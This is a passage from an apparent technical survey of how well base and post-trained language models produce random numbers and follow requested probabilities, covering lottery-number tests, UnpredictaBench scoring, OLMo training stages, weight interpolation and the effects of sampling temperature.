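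One result in the survey hints at what tuning can do. Bruckner tried to identify each model's family from its answers, and a model's nearest neighbour in the data belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But a model NVIDIA built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Alibaba's Qwen models than to those of any Llama. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite what a model inherits. This is one case, and it concerns the whole set of tasks more than random numbers.

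Some of the variation comes from how a company serves a model, so a result for a closed model reflects the service as well as the weights. Bruckner compared answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that, like TV, runs from 0 to 1. The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between answers from the same model on two providers, and 0.46 between answers from two different models.

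Tests of the same model can also disagree. *GPT-5.4 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a third-party web page that summarises Bruckner's data, shows GPT-5.4 answering 47 in 16 of 30 calls (53%) when asked for a number from 1 to 100. In the test by Jang and colleagues, no number made up more than 11% of answers. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. It may be because Bruckner's prompts demanded a one-word answer, or the model behind the service may have changed between the two tests.

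### Tests from the autumn of 2026

More recent models still concentrate their answers. On 1 September 2026, Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six tuned models for six different numbers from 1 to 49. Each model received 200 calls, divided among four wordings. With almost 14 million possible tickets, a fair generator would repeat one within 200 draws in only about one of every 700 experiments, but every model repeated tickets heavily.

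| Model | Valid tickets | Different tickets | Share of the most common ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 200 | 8 | 50.5% |
| Mistral Large | 188 | 24 | 26.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 200 | 30 | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 196 | 36 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 200 | 36 | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 200 | 93 | 22.5% |

Each ticket looks reasonable on its own. The average number in each model's tickets was between 24.4 and 27.0, close to the 25 that fair draws would give. The problem appears only across calls, because a thousand people who asked the same model for lottery numbers would share a few tickets. The smallest number on every model's most common ticket was 7, and Gemini and Grok had the same most common ticket: 7, 14, 23, 31, 42 and 48.

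Wording again changed the results a great deal. Grok's most common ticket made up 8% of its replies to "Give me six different random numbers between 1 and 49", and 72% when the prompt asked for "lottery numbers". Żatuchin used each provider's default settings, which the providers do not disclose, and did not check whether any service was replaying stored replies. Either the settings or replayed replies could have made the answers look more concentrated than the models' own probabilities.

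Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them harder to compare with a base model that answers directly. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning users cannot switch off. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tests six models, among them GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning at a high setting and at the lowest one available, which turns reasoning off where the model allows it. Gemini 3.8 Flash has no setting without reasoning.

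*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests requested odds more finely, using matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. If the payoffs are unequal, a player may do best by choosing heads with a probability other than 50%. The experiment prescribes nine such probabilities to GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models. In the version with a randomizer, the first three models each make 3,240 decisions, 360 per probability, with a new conversation for every decision. With 360 decisions, chance typically moves the share of heads by at most about 2.6 percentage points.

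Testing nine probabilities can distinguish two kinds of failure that a single 70/30 test cannot. A model that follows the odds imperfectly would choose heads more often as the prescribed probability rises. A model that picks the likelier side, as GPT-4o did in the swap test, would switch from almost never choosing heads to almost always choosing it when the prescribed probability passes about 50%. The experiment also compares the models with and without a random number generator. With the generator, a model only has to apply the odds to the number it receives. GPT-4o did this correctly on the 70/30 choice but usually got it wrong on the equal-odds choice among the numbers 1 to 5.

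## Wider spread against answers outside the requested range

In most comparisons, tuned models are more likely than base models to give an answer the prompt allows. Measured distances from the requested odds often don't reflect this advantage, because researchers tend to calculate them from the valid answers alone. For example, the near-uniform result for the base Mistral 7B in Ansari's study was calculated from less than 3% of its output. A base model can therefore have a better spread among its valid answers and still be less useful to someone who needs a number.

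### How UnpredictaBench scores a model

The 448 problems in UnpredictaBench, which Abaskohi and colleagues released in June 2026, cover more than coin flips and random integers. In some, the model must give one draw from a named statistical distribution. In others, it is given a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components that each have a 3% to 6% chance of failing, and must say how many failed. In others, it is given a short Python program that uses random numbers and must give a possible output. GPT-5.4 wrote 398 of the problems. A human annotator wrote the other 50, in which the model must give a shuffled list or the outcome of an unpredictable event, such as which of three servers replies first.

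Each model answers each problem in 100 separate calls, at a temperature of 1 and usually with reasoning off. The team uses three measures to compare the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution.

The main score, KS@N, is the share of problems on which N answers pass a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every point on the number line, the test compares the share of the model's answers at or below that point with the share of the true draws, and the largest gap decides the result. Abaskohi and colleagues fail a model only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries, which means a gap of about 0.22 for 100 answers and about 0.32 for 50.

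A model can pass this test without spreading its answers at all. In the problem about the six components, the chance that none of them fails is 0.76. A model that always answered 0 would have a gap of 0.24, so it would fail with 100 answers and pass with 50. Every model passes with a single answer, and the test gets harder with more answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 97.8% of the problems with two answers and on 4.7% with 100. With 100 answers, the best model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, passed on 32.6%, and Python's random number generator passed on all the problems. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* used 1,000 separate calls per distribution, and 10 of 11 models failed on all 15 distributions.

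The second measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The team smooths each set of answers into a curve and measures how far the two curves lie from their average. In this version, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical curves to 0.69 for curves that don't overlap.

The third measure starts from the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to match the target. It depends on the units of the problem, so the team normalises it. They pool the model's answers with true draws, split the pool at random 999 times, and count how many standard deviations the model's distance lies above the average distance for the random splits. The Python generator scores about 0, and higher scores are worse.

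### Three models before and after tuning

Abaskohi and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three small models on the 398 problems that GPT-5.4 wrote.

| Model | KS@100, base | KS@100, tuned | Jensen–Shannon, base | Jensen–Shannon, tuned | Wasserstein score, base | Wasserstein score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 16.6% | 13.3% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 6.1 | 22.4 |
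| Ministral 3 3B | 17.8% | 16.6% | 0.38 | 0.27 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Abaskohi and colleagues write that KS@100 improves modestly after tuning in all three models, but by their own numbers it falls. The mistake seems to come from a column they label as the change from base to tuned but calculated as base minus tuned. The tuned models' scores elsewhere in the paper confirm the drop. For example, the tuned Llama scores 2.76% on the same 398 problems in a table about sample sizes.

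Only Llama had a large drop, from 45 problems passed before tuning to 11 afterwards. Qwen went from 66 to 53. Ministral went from 71 to 66, a difference small enough that it might disappear in another run. With 50 answers per problem, the base model still does better in all three pairs, and Llama again drops the most, from 23.1% to 5.5%.

The team concludes that tuning mostly reduces the diversity of the answers. They illustrate this with Llama 3.2 1B on a program that counts successes in trials with unequal probabilities. The base version's answers covered many of the possible totals, while the tuned version's clustered at the low end. In both versions, the token probabilities closely matched the sampled answers, so the sampler did not cause the narrowing. On a second problem, whose target distribution peaks at both ends and dips in the middle, neither version reproduced the shape.

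Ministral does not fit that conclusion well. Half of the 398 problems have narrow targets and half have wide ones. If tuning had narrowed the model's distribution, its performance should have dropped most on the wide ones. The tuned Ministral passed 42 wide problems, compared with 38 for the base model, and 24 narrow ones, compared with 33. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence also improved a good deal.

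The two distance measures therefore moved in both directions. Abaskohi and colleagues say this is because base models sometimes give impossible values, which increase the distance, and tuning reduces these errors. This could account for Ministral's improvement, but not for Llama's Wasserstein score, which almost quadrupled after tuning. The explanation also conflicts with the paper's appendix, according to which the team discarded values outside the allowed range and asked the model again, so those values couldn't have affected the distances. Since the main text separates badly formed replies from impossible values, it is unclear which of them the scores include.

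### A die roll under different rules

The choice of rule can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose a prompt asks for the roll of a fair die. In 20% of calls, Model A writes something other than a number from 1 to 6, as a base model might, or a tuned model at a very high temperature. In the other 80%, it gives each number equally often. Model B always answers 4.

Model B gives an allowed answer in every call, while model A does so in only 80% of calls, so B is better by that measure. The table shows how far each model's distribution is from that of a fair die. It lists model A three times, once with its invalid answers discarded, once with them counted as 7, and once with them counted as 20.

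| Measure | A, invalid discarded | A, invalid answers are 7 | A, invalid answers are 20 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Model A matches the target distribution exactly if invalid answers are discarded. Its total variation distance is 0.20 when they are counted, because each of the six numbers gets 0.033 less probability than it should and invalid answers get 0.20. Model A is still much closer to the target than B. It would also usually pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 100 answers, which B would always fail.

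The Wasserstein distance can reverse the ranking because it depends on how far the invalid answers are from the valid range. Model B's constant 4 is on average 1.5 away from a fair roll, so its distance is 1.5. If model A's stray answers are all 20, a fifth of its probability has to move an average of 16.5 places, which gives a distance of 3.3. The two models tie when the stray answers are 11. A refusal or a sentence has no place on the number line, so a researcher has to discard it or invent a penalty.

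Which model is better also depends on the use. B is better for someone who needs one legal move in a board game. A is much better for simulating a thousand rolls, because a program can discard its out-of-range replies and ask again, but no filter can recover the five numbers that B never returns.

Retrying failed replies also affects the scores. In UnpredictaBench, Abaskohi and colleagues allowed up to five retries and skipped a call if every attempt failed. On the 30 problems about unpredictable events, the tuned Llama 3.2 1B needed a retry in 68.6% of calls and averaged 4.3 attempts per answer, yet it had the highest KS@100 of any model, 59.1%. GPT-5.4 never needed a retry and scored 6.7%. Llama's score corresponds to 13 problems out of 22, so it seems that eight of the 30 were left out. Counting its failed replies would have placed Llama much lower.

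### The same trade-off in 2023 and 2024

Renda and colleagues had found this trade-off in 2023. Besides random decimals, they asked LLaMA-7B and its tuned version, Alpaca-7B, for sentences from a small invented grammar, which allows 468 sentences and sets a fixed probability for every choice. For instance, 40% of the nouns should be "cat". Alpaca's sentences followed the grammar more often than LLaMA's, but their probabilities were further from the target and changed more when the researchers swapped the example sentences in the prompt.

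Their error measure ignores invalid answers, as in the first column of the die table, so obeying the grammar does not improve Alpaca's score. Even with invalid answers ignored, only the base models with 30 and 65 billion parameters came close to a target, and only for uniform decimals with at least one example in the prompt. Every model was far off on the grammar.

Lovering and colleagues measured the two abilities separately in 2024, in the eight pairs they also tested on uniform integers. Many of their problems describe a bag of marbles in two colours and stop just before naming the colour of a randomly drawn marble. The table gives the lowest and highest total probability on the valid options among the eight pairs.

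| Type of problem | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| Everyday situations | 0.42 to 0.63 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| Uniform integers | 0.82 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.00 |

Base models' low probabilities of a valid answer partly reflect the prompts. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence about a marble can correctly continue with a word other than a colour. The sentences about integers end with "the number", so little besides a number can follow, and there the base models gave valid answers nearly as reliably as the tuned ones. In two of the eight pairs, tuning slightly lowered the probability of a valid answer.

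Their distance measure penalises a model for putting probability on answers outside the given options. In practice it equals the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct ones. With 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of the other, the correct probabilities are 0.34 and 0.66. A model that always names the more common colour scores 0.48. A model that splits its probability between the colours in the correct ratio, but gives them only 36% in total, scores 0.47, so the two failures are almost equally bad by this measure.

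With that rule, the tuned model did better than its base on the colour problems in seven of the eight pairs. On the everyday situations, each did better in four pairs. On uniform integers, the base model did better in every pair, scoring 0.13 to 0.21 against the tuned model's 0.22 to 0.71 (lower is better). Tuning helped most where the base model often failed to name an option. Where the base model already gave valid answers, tuning mainly did harm, by concentrating probability on fewer answers.

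The tuned models divided their probability badly even between the two colours. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when 50.2% was correct. The tuned Yi 1.5 9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, gave more than 95% to the colour the prompt named first, although it was the rarer one. A rule that always gives 70% to the more common colour would have had a distance of 0.15, half that of the best tuned model, GPT-3.5, at 0.30.

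### Allowed answers and correct odds

Giving an allowed answer and dividing probability correctly among the allowed answers are different abilities, and a model can gain one while losing the other. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a 2026 post that summarises work by Baldelli and colleagues, describes how 12 models, most of them already tuned, were trained to produce single numbers with the right probabilities for 24 kinds of distribution. Some of the models had given valid numbers almost every time before this training, but their answers still moved much closer to the target, including on six kinds of distribution left out of the training. This suggests that tuned models don't miss the requested odds only because they misunderstand the task or the format.

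The researchers also asked the models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the answer positions. The training made the spread more even for most models, but the researchers do not count a low total variation distance as a success when a model wrote few usable questions.

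## From base model to final release, stage by stage

Comparing a base model with its final tuned version shows the total effect of post-training but not which stages caused it. To find that out, researchers need a copy of the model from after each stage, and most developers publish only the first and last versions. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released OLMo 2 with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning.

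### Four checkpoints of one model

Jang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same five targets as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with 200 calls per target. The table shows the mean total variation distance (TV) from the requested odds.

| Checkpoint | Mean TV | Change from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
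| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | +0.031 |

The distance grew at every stage. SFT and DPO added about the same amount, and together they account for 85% of the rise.

The effect of the last step, reinforcement learning, is the least certain. With 200 calls per target, chance typically moves the difference between two such means by up to about 0.02. A second random seed put the checkpoints in the same order, which makes it less likely that the order is due to chance. But the base Mistral's mean moved from 0.20 to 0.16 between the same two seeds, which is more than reinforcement learning added here.

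The base OLMo 2 was already a poor sampler, and post-training made it worse. A model that ignored the odds and spread its answers evenly would average 0.18 on this panel, or about 0.20 with the noise of 200 calls per target, and the base model did slightly worse than that. A model that gave one likely answer every time would average 0.54, and the final OLMo 2 is about two thirds of the way from the base model's score to that one.

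SFT can raise TV much more than it did in OLMo 2. The public description of the tuned Mistral 7B mentions no reinforcement learning from human feedback after SFT, and the model's mean TV was 0.26 above its base's, about three times the rise that SFT caused in OLMo 2. In West and Potts's experiment, however, Tulu-SFT showed the smallest effect of the four tuned versions. Knowing which stage a model went through is therefore little help in predicting the size of the effect, which also depends on the developer's data and settings.

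### Extra training without instructions

Jang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to test whether any long run of additional training reduces a model's ability to spread its answers, whatever the training text contains. Alibaba made this model by continuing to pretrain the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, mostly code and ordinary text, with no instruction tuning.

Its mean TV was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. The small improvement over the base model could come from a change of random seed alone, so it is safest to assume that the extra pretraining changed nothing.

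This rules out the amount of training as the cause, at least for Qwen2.5, but it doesn't show which of the other differences between continued pretraining and instruction tuning matter. The replies in tuning data usually come in chat format and are more alike than web text, and the later stages also reward good answers.

### Adding a fraction of the tuning

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and tuning changes them. If someone subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's, the result is a list of all the changes that tuning made. Adding half of each change to the base model produces a model halfway between the two. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and $\alpha$ for the fraction,

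$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If a weight is 0.30 in the base model and 0.34 in the released tuned model, it becomes 0.32 at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 1.25$ it becomes 0.35, because the change from base to tuned is extended by a quarter.

Jang and colleagues did this for two pairs of models. In OLMo 2 they scaled only the change from the base model to the SFT checkpoint, and in Qwen2.5 they scaled the whole change from the base model to the final tuned model. They gave every version the same prompt, which they had written for base models and which included three worked examples. They measured the TV from 200 calls per target. They also read the probability of the modal answer directly and averaged it over the five targets.

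| Fraction of the change added | OLMo 2, mean TV | OLMo 2, modal answer | Qwen2.5, mean TV | Qwen2.5, modal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 1 (released model) | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

Applying more of the change increased the error in both models, though not in proportion. The first quarter of the change had no measurable effect on OLMo 2, whose TV was 0.234 at that point, and most of its increase came in the second half. Qwen2.5's TV rose steadily and slowed only beyond the released model, where it was already close to 0.54, the TV of always giving the same answer.

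The two models went wrong in different ways. A model that matched all five targets exactly would give the modal answer an average probability of 0.46, because the likeliest answers have requested probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. Qwen2.5's average was far higher. OLMo 2's average after SFT was about right, at 0.477, but its TV was 0.317, so it must have favoured the wrong answers on some targets, or been too concentrated on some and too flat on others. SFT therefore made OLMo 2's answers less accurate without making the model settle on one answer each time.

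Training does not move the weights in a straight line, so the versions between 0 and 1 are not the same as checkpoints from partway through training. The weights at 1.25 lie outside the range that training produced, and part of the extra error there could come from general damage to the model.

### Whether the prompts explain the gap

In nearly every comparison so far, the base model and the tuned model receive different prompts. Often the base model gets worked examples in plain text, while the tuned model gets only the request in chat format. Because the weights and the prompt both change, the prompt could be responsible for the gap.

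The earlier comparisons don't rule out that a tuned model would spread its answers as well as its base if both were prompted in the same way. There are good reasons to suspect that the prompt matters. Worked examples teach a model the format and show it that similar requests have different answers, and Renda and colleagues found that more examples usually brought a model closer to the target. Chat format could have the opposite effect, since tuned models learn their habits from text with chat markers, and the markers may trigger those habits. Samanta and colleagues showed that a base model's favourite numbers change a great deal with the opening words of the reply.

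The scaling experiment tests that claim because it changes only the weights. With the prompt fixed, Qwen2.5 rose by 0.261, from 0.198 to 0.459. In the usual design, with chat format for the tuned model, it rose by 0.337, from 0.203 to 0.540. The weights alone therefore produce roughly three quarters of the gap. The remaining 0.08 may come from the chat format, from the missing examples or partly from chance, since the two results come from separate runs. For OLMo 2 after SFT, the prompt made almost no difference on average (0.317 with the base-style prompt and 0.321 in chat format). The switch from worked examples to chat cannot explain OLMo 2's later rises, from SFT to DPO and from DPO to reinforcement learning, because those compare tuned models with each other.

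The results are similar for story writing. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) asked five base models and their tuned versions to continue stories from a premise and the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. They gave the tuned models both a plain-text prompt and a chat prompt. Even with the plain-text prompt, all five wrote less varied stories than their base models, and the chat prompt reduced the variety further in almost every comparison.

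The fixed prompt in the scaling experiment was a plain-text list of questions and answers, the format that suits a base model. This may favour the tuned model, because a chat model given such a prompt can revert to continuing the text as its base would. If that happened, the figure for a chat product would be closer to 0.540. The reverse test, with both models in chat format, is hard to interpret because a base model has had little or no training with the chat markers.

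### Which stage narrows longer text

Researchers who study variety in stories, explanations and code have also tried to find which training stage reduces it, and they disagree. One of the earliest attempts, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used a series of models trained in a controlled set-up. It separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety among its complete outputs, and reports that SFT and the reward-based steps affect the two differently. The stage responsible may therefore be different for tokens and for whole texts.

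*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the public SFT and DPO versions of the Zephyr model. DPO cut average entropy per token by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, but a separate measure of sameness across whole answers rose only from 0% to 4%.

Other studies each trace the loss of diversity mainly to one stage. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that the loss comes early, during SFT. As models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed fell, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the loss to DPO. They compared each model's stories with 50 human stories per premise. In both generations of OLMo they tested, the share of the human range that the model covered fell most steeply at DPO, and reinforcement learning had little effect.

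Such a disagreement persists even when the models and their training data are the same. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also examines story writing by the 7B OLMo 2 checkpoints, using the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in the text. SFT reduced the branching factor more than DPO did, by 42.3% against 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, with a drop of 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT.

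*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) found a loss of variety at every stage of one 7B model's training. The researchers gave a base model ten replies to the same request and measured how much the earlier replies helped it predict the last. The base model being tested received raw prompts, while the tuned versions received prompts in chat format, so the drop at SFT may be partly a prompt effect, as in the number experiments.

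So for one set of four checkpoints, the stage with the largest effect is DPO, SFT or neither, depending on what the researchers measured. When the prompt requested specific odds, SFT and DPO added almost equal amounts. A ranking of stages based on stories may not hold for random numbers, where the wording can't vary.

### The same stages with different data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) argue in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the training data matters as much as the stage. They used OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute released in several series built from one 7B base model. The Think series learned to write out its reasoning, using examples generated by two other models. Instruct learned to answer directly, using a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO and used only reinforcement learning.

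Each model wrote 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks. Variety is the average difference in meaning between replies, and the table shows its change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Series | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

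Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened at SFT. Instruct lost less at SFT and more at DPO, and the two ended at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the narrow set of teacher models that produced Think's training examples.

The comparison is less clean than the table suggests, because the two series differ in starting checkpoint as well as data. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62%, and training on the broader data recovered part of the loss. This supports the claim that data matters, since the same method can narrow a model or widen it again.

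The reasoning that Think writes before each answer could also have made its answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues switched the reasoning off and reported that no task recovered any variety, but their own per-task figures show that summaries did. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's variety score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose sharply on two sets of news articles. The summaries also became worse, so part of the new variety may consist of mistakes. On most other tasks the scores barely moved.

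### Stages in a fixed order

Each checkpoint starts from the one before it. Jang and colleagues point out that their OLMo 2 stages are "cumulative rather than factorial", so the researchers cannot isolate the effect of any single stage. The rise of 0.090 at DPO is the effect of DPO on a model that SFT had already changed. The same DPO training might have had a larger or smaller effect if applied directly to the base model.

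OLMo 3 shows that the order of the stages can hide a stage's effect. DPO removed little variety from Think, which had little left to lose, but it removed 23 points from Instruct, which had more. There is a similar limit on how far the scores for requested odds can fall, and reinforcement learning came last in OLMo 2, when the model had the least room to get worse.

Separating the effects of the three stages would take eight models built from one base with the same data: the base itself, one model for each stage alone, one for each pair, and one with all three. RL-Zero is one of the missing models. It kept 93% of the variety, which suggests that reinforcement learning alone reduces variety only a little. But it also learned less. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, depending on the version, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and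 a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Karouzos and colleagues did not ask it for random numbers, so the effect of reinforcement learning alone on requested odds is still unmeasured.

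## Raising the sampling temperature of a tuned model

Most users can't undo a model's training, but they can usually change its sampling temperature. Raising it flattens the model's probabilities and makes replies more varied, but this is an imperfect repair for a model that gives the same number every time. It flattens probabilities across the whole vocabulary, including the many thousands of tokens that are not answers, and it cannot change which token is most likely.

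### How temperature changes the probabilities

The sampler divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

On the right, $p_i$ is the token's probability at $T = 1$. The two forms are equal because a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant, which cancels because it is the same for every token. Temperature therefore raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 2$ this means taking square roots. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at $T = 1$ is 10 times as likely at $T = 2$ and 10,000 times as likely at $T = 0.5$.

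Changing the temperature never changes the order of the token probabilities, because it raises them all to the same positive power before rescaling them. As the temperature rises, the probabilities become more equal, and as it falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is greedy decoding. So if a prompt asks for A 70% of the time and the model gives A 30% and B 70%, a higher temperature can raise A to 50% at most.

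Suppose a tuned model asked for a number from 1 to 10 gives one answer a probability of 0.97 and splits the other 0.03 evenly among the remaining nine. That answer is then 291 times as likely as any other. At $T = 2$ this ratio falls to the square root of 291, about 17, and the answer's probability falls to 17/(17 + 9), or about 0.65. Lowering the probability to 0.20, which is still twice what a uniform choice would give, requires a ratio of 2.25 and therefore a temperature of ln 291 / ln 2.25, or about 7.

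### Tokens that are not answers

The calculation above left out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the model also has 100,000 unwanted tokens, each with a logit 20 nats below the favourite's. At $T = 1$, each is about two billionths as likely as the favourite, and together they have 0.0002 times its probability. At $T = 2$, the gap shrinks to 10 nats, and the unwanted tokens together become 4.5 times as likely as the favourite. They then have 82% of the combined probability of the favourite and the unwanted tokens.

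The next table combines the ten answers with the 100,000 unwanted tokens.

| Temperature | Favourite's share of the valid answers | Valid mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.9998 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0009 |

At the temperature that reduces the favourite's share of valid replies to 0.20, about one reply in 1,150 is valid. In real models the unwanted tokens have many different logits, so valid replies may become this rare at a lower or higher temperature.

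West and Potts tested whether their tuned models were less uniform only because they had less entropy. They sampled the 8B models at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. For each tuned model, they chose the lowest temperature at which its next-token distribution had at least as much entropy as the base model's. In many cases the tuned model then had much more entropy than the base model, but its answers were still less uniform. West and Potts concluded that the extra entropy came mostly from probability moving to invalid answers.

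In the example, the next-token entropy at $T = 2$ is 9.5 nats, about four times the 2.3 nats of an even choice among ten numbers, yet the favourite still makes up 65% of the valid answers. Matching next-token entropy therefore doesn't make the answers equally spread. The experiment shows that a tuned model with as much next-token entropy as its base can still be a worse random number generator, but not that its valid answers would stay less uniform at every temperature.

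Baldelli and colleagues measured how quickly valid answers become rarer as temperature rises. They asked 12 tuned models for single draws from 12 kinds of distribution, at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. The table shows, for two of the models, the share of replies that were valid numbers.

| Temperature | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 68.0% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 62.6% |
| 1.5 | 77.9% | 24.5% |
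| 2 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Some models kept giving valid numbers at higher temperatures. Qwen3-14B still did so in 91.6% of replies at $T = 2$. But at $T = 3$ no model gave valid numbers in more than 30% of replies, and at $T = 5$ almost no replies were valid.

Raising the temperature improved accuracy modestly. Baldelli and colleagues measured error as the Wasserstein distance between the valid answers and the target, divided by the width of the target's middle 90%. For Qwen3-14B, this error fell from 0.246 at $T = 1$ to 0.209 at $T = 3$. Training the same model to match stated distributions reduced it to about 0.1 without any change in temperature.

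The comparison also gave temperature an unrealistic advantage by using whichever setting turned out best for each prompt, regardless of how many replies were valid. Even at those settings, 10 of the 12 models did worse than their specially trained versions. The two exceptions were the smallest Qwen and Gemma models, and the Qwen result rests on few valid answers.

The best evidence for a higher temperature comes from UnpredictaBench. Abaskohi and colleagues ran three tuned models at five temperatures and counted the problems on which 100 answers passed their statistical test. The table averages the scores for the text and code problems.

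| Temperature | Nemotron 3 Super | Ministral 3 3B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 20.0% | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 34.2% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| 1.2 | 39.6% | 19.3% | 7.8% |
| 1.5 | 39.4% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from raising the temperature to $T = 1$. Above that, Nemotron gained about five percentage points and OLMo about three, while Ministral's score fell at 1.5. These scores don't reflect the main drawback of a high temperature, which is failed replies, because the benchmark retries them.

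The benchmark's other measures are less favourable. The Jensen–Shannon divergence worsened with every rise in temperature in all three models. The Wasserstein score hardly changed, and OLMo's remained very poor, between 27.5 and 28.4. A higher temperature can help a model whose distribution is already roughly right, but it does little for one that assigns its probability to the wrong values.

### How high the temperature would have to be

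For a choice between two options, the temperature that would produce the right odds is the model's logit gap divided by the correct gap, which is 0.85 nats for a 70/30 split.

Jang and colleagues used the token probabilities in OpenAI's interface to measure the gaps between GPT-4o's two most likely answers. The table compares these gaps with the ones the requested odds would produce.

| Requested odds (%) | GPT-4o's top-two gap (nats) | Correct gap (nats) | Temperature needed |
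|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 14.75 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | 0.51 | 7 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | over 16 | 0.29 | over 55 |
| 50/0/0/0/50 | 9.21 | 0 | no finite value |

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2. On the 70/30 request, GPT-4o would give the less likely option about once in 2.5 million calls at $T = 1$ and once in 1,600 calls at $T = 2$.

A higher limit wouldn't solve the problem, because each request needs its own temperature. The values in the table also correct only the top two answers and may leave the others wrong. No temperature can satisfy the last request, which is for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4. An extremely high temperature would make 1 and 5 equally likely, but it would make 2, 3 and 4 just as likely. Even if the sampler allowed only the numbers 1 to 5, each would get 20%, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.60 from the request. Always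 answering 1, as GPT-4o did, is closer, with a TV of 0.50.

Stating the odds in the prompt widened the gap on the 70/30 request from 6.50 nats to 14.75. This fits the swap test, in which GPT-4o always chose whichever option the prompt made more likely.

The team found a similarly small effect of temperature in a survey test. GPT-4o answered 13 opinion questions as 100 simulated people, and the team compared its answers with those of real respondents. The mean TV was 0.490 at $T = 0.7$, 0.479 at 1.0, 0.471 at 1.3 and 0.463 at 1.5. When the team varied top-p (nucleus truncation) between 0.5 and 1, the mean TV stayed between 0.482 and 0.493, with no clear trend.

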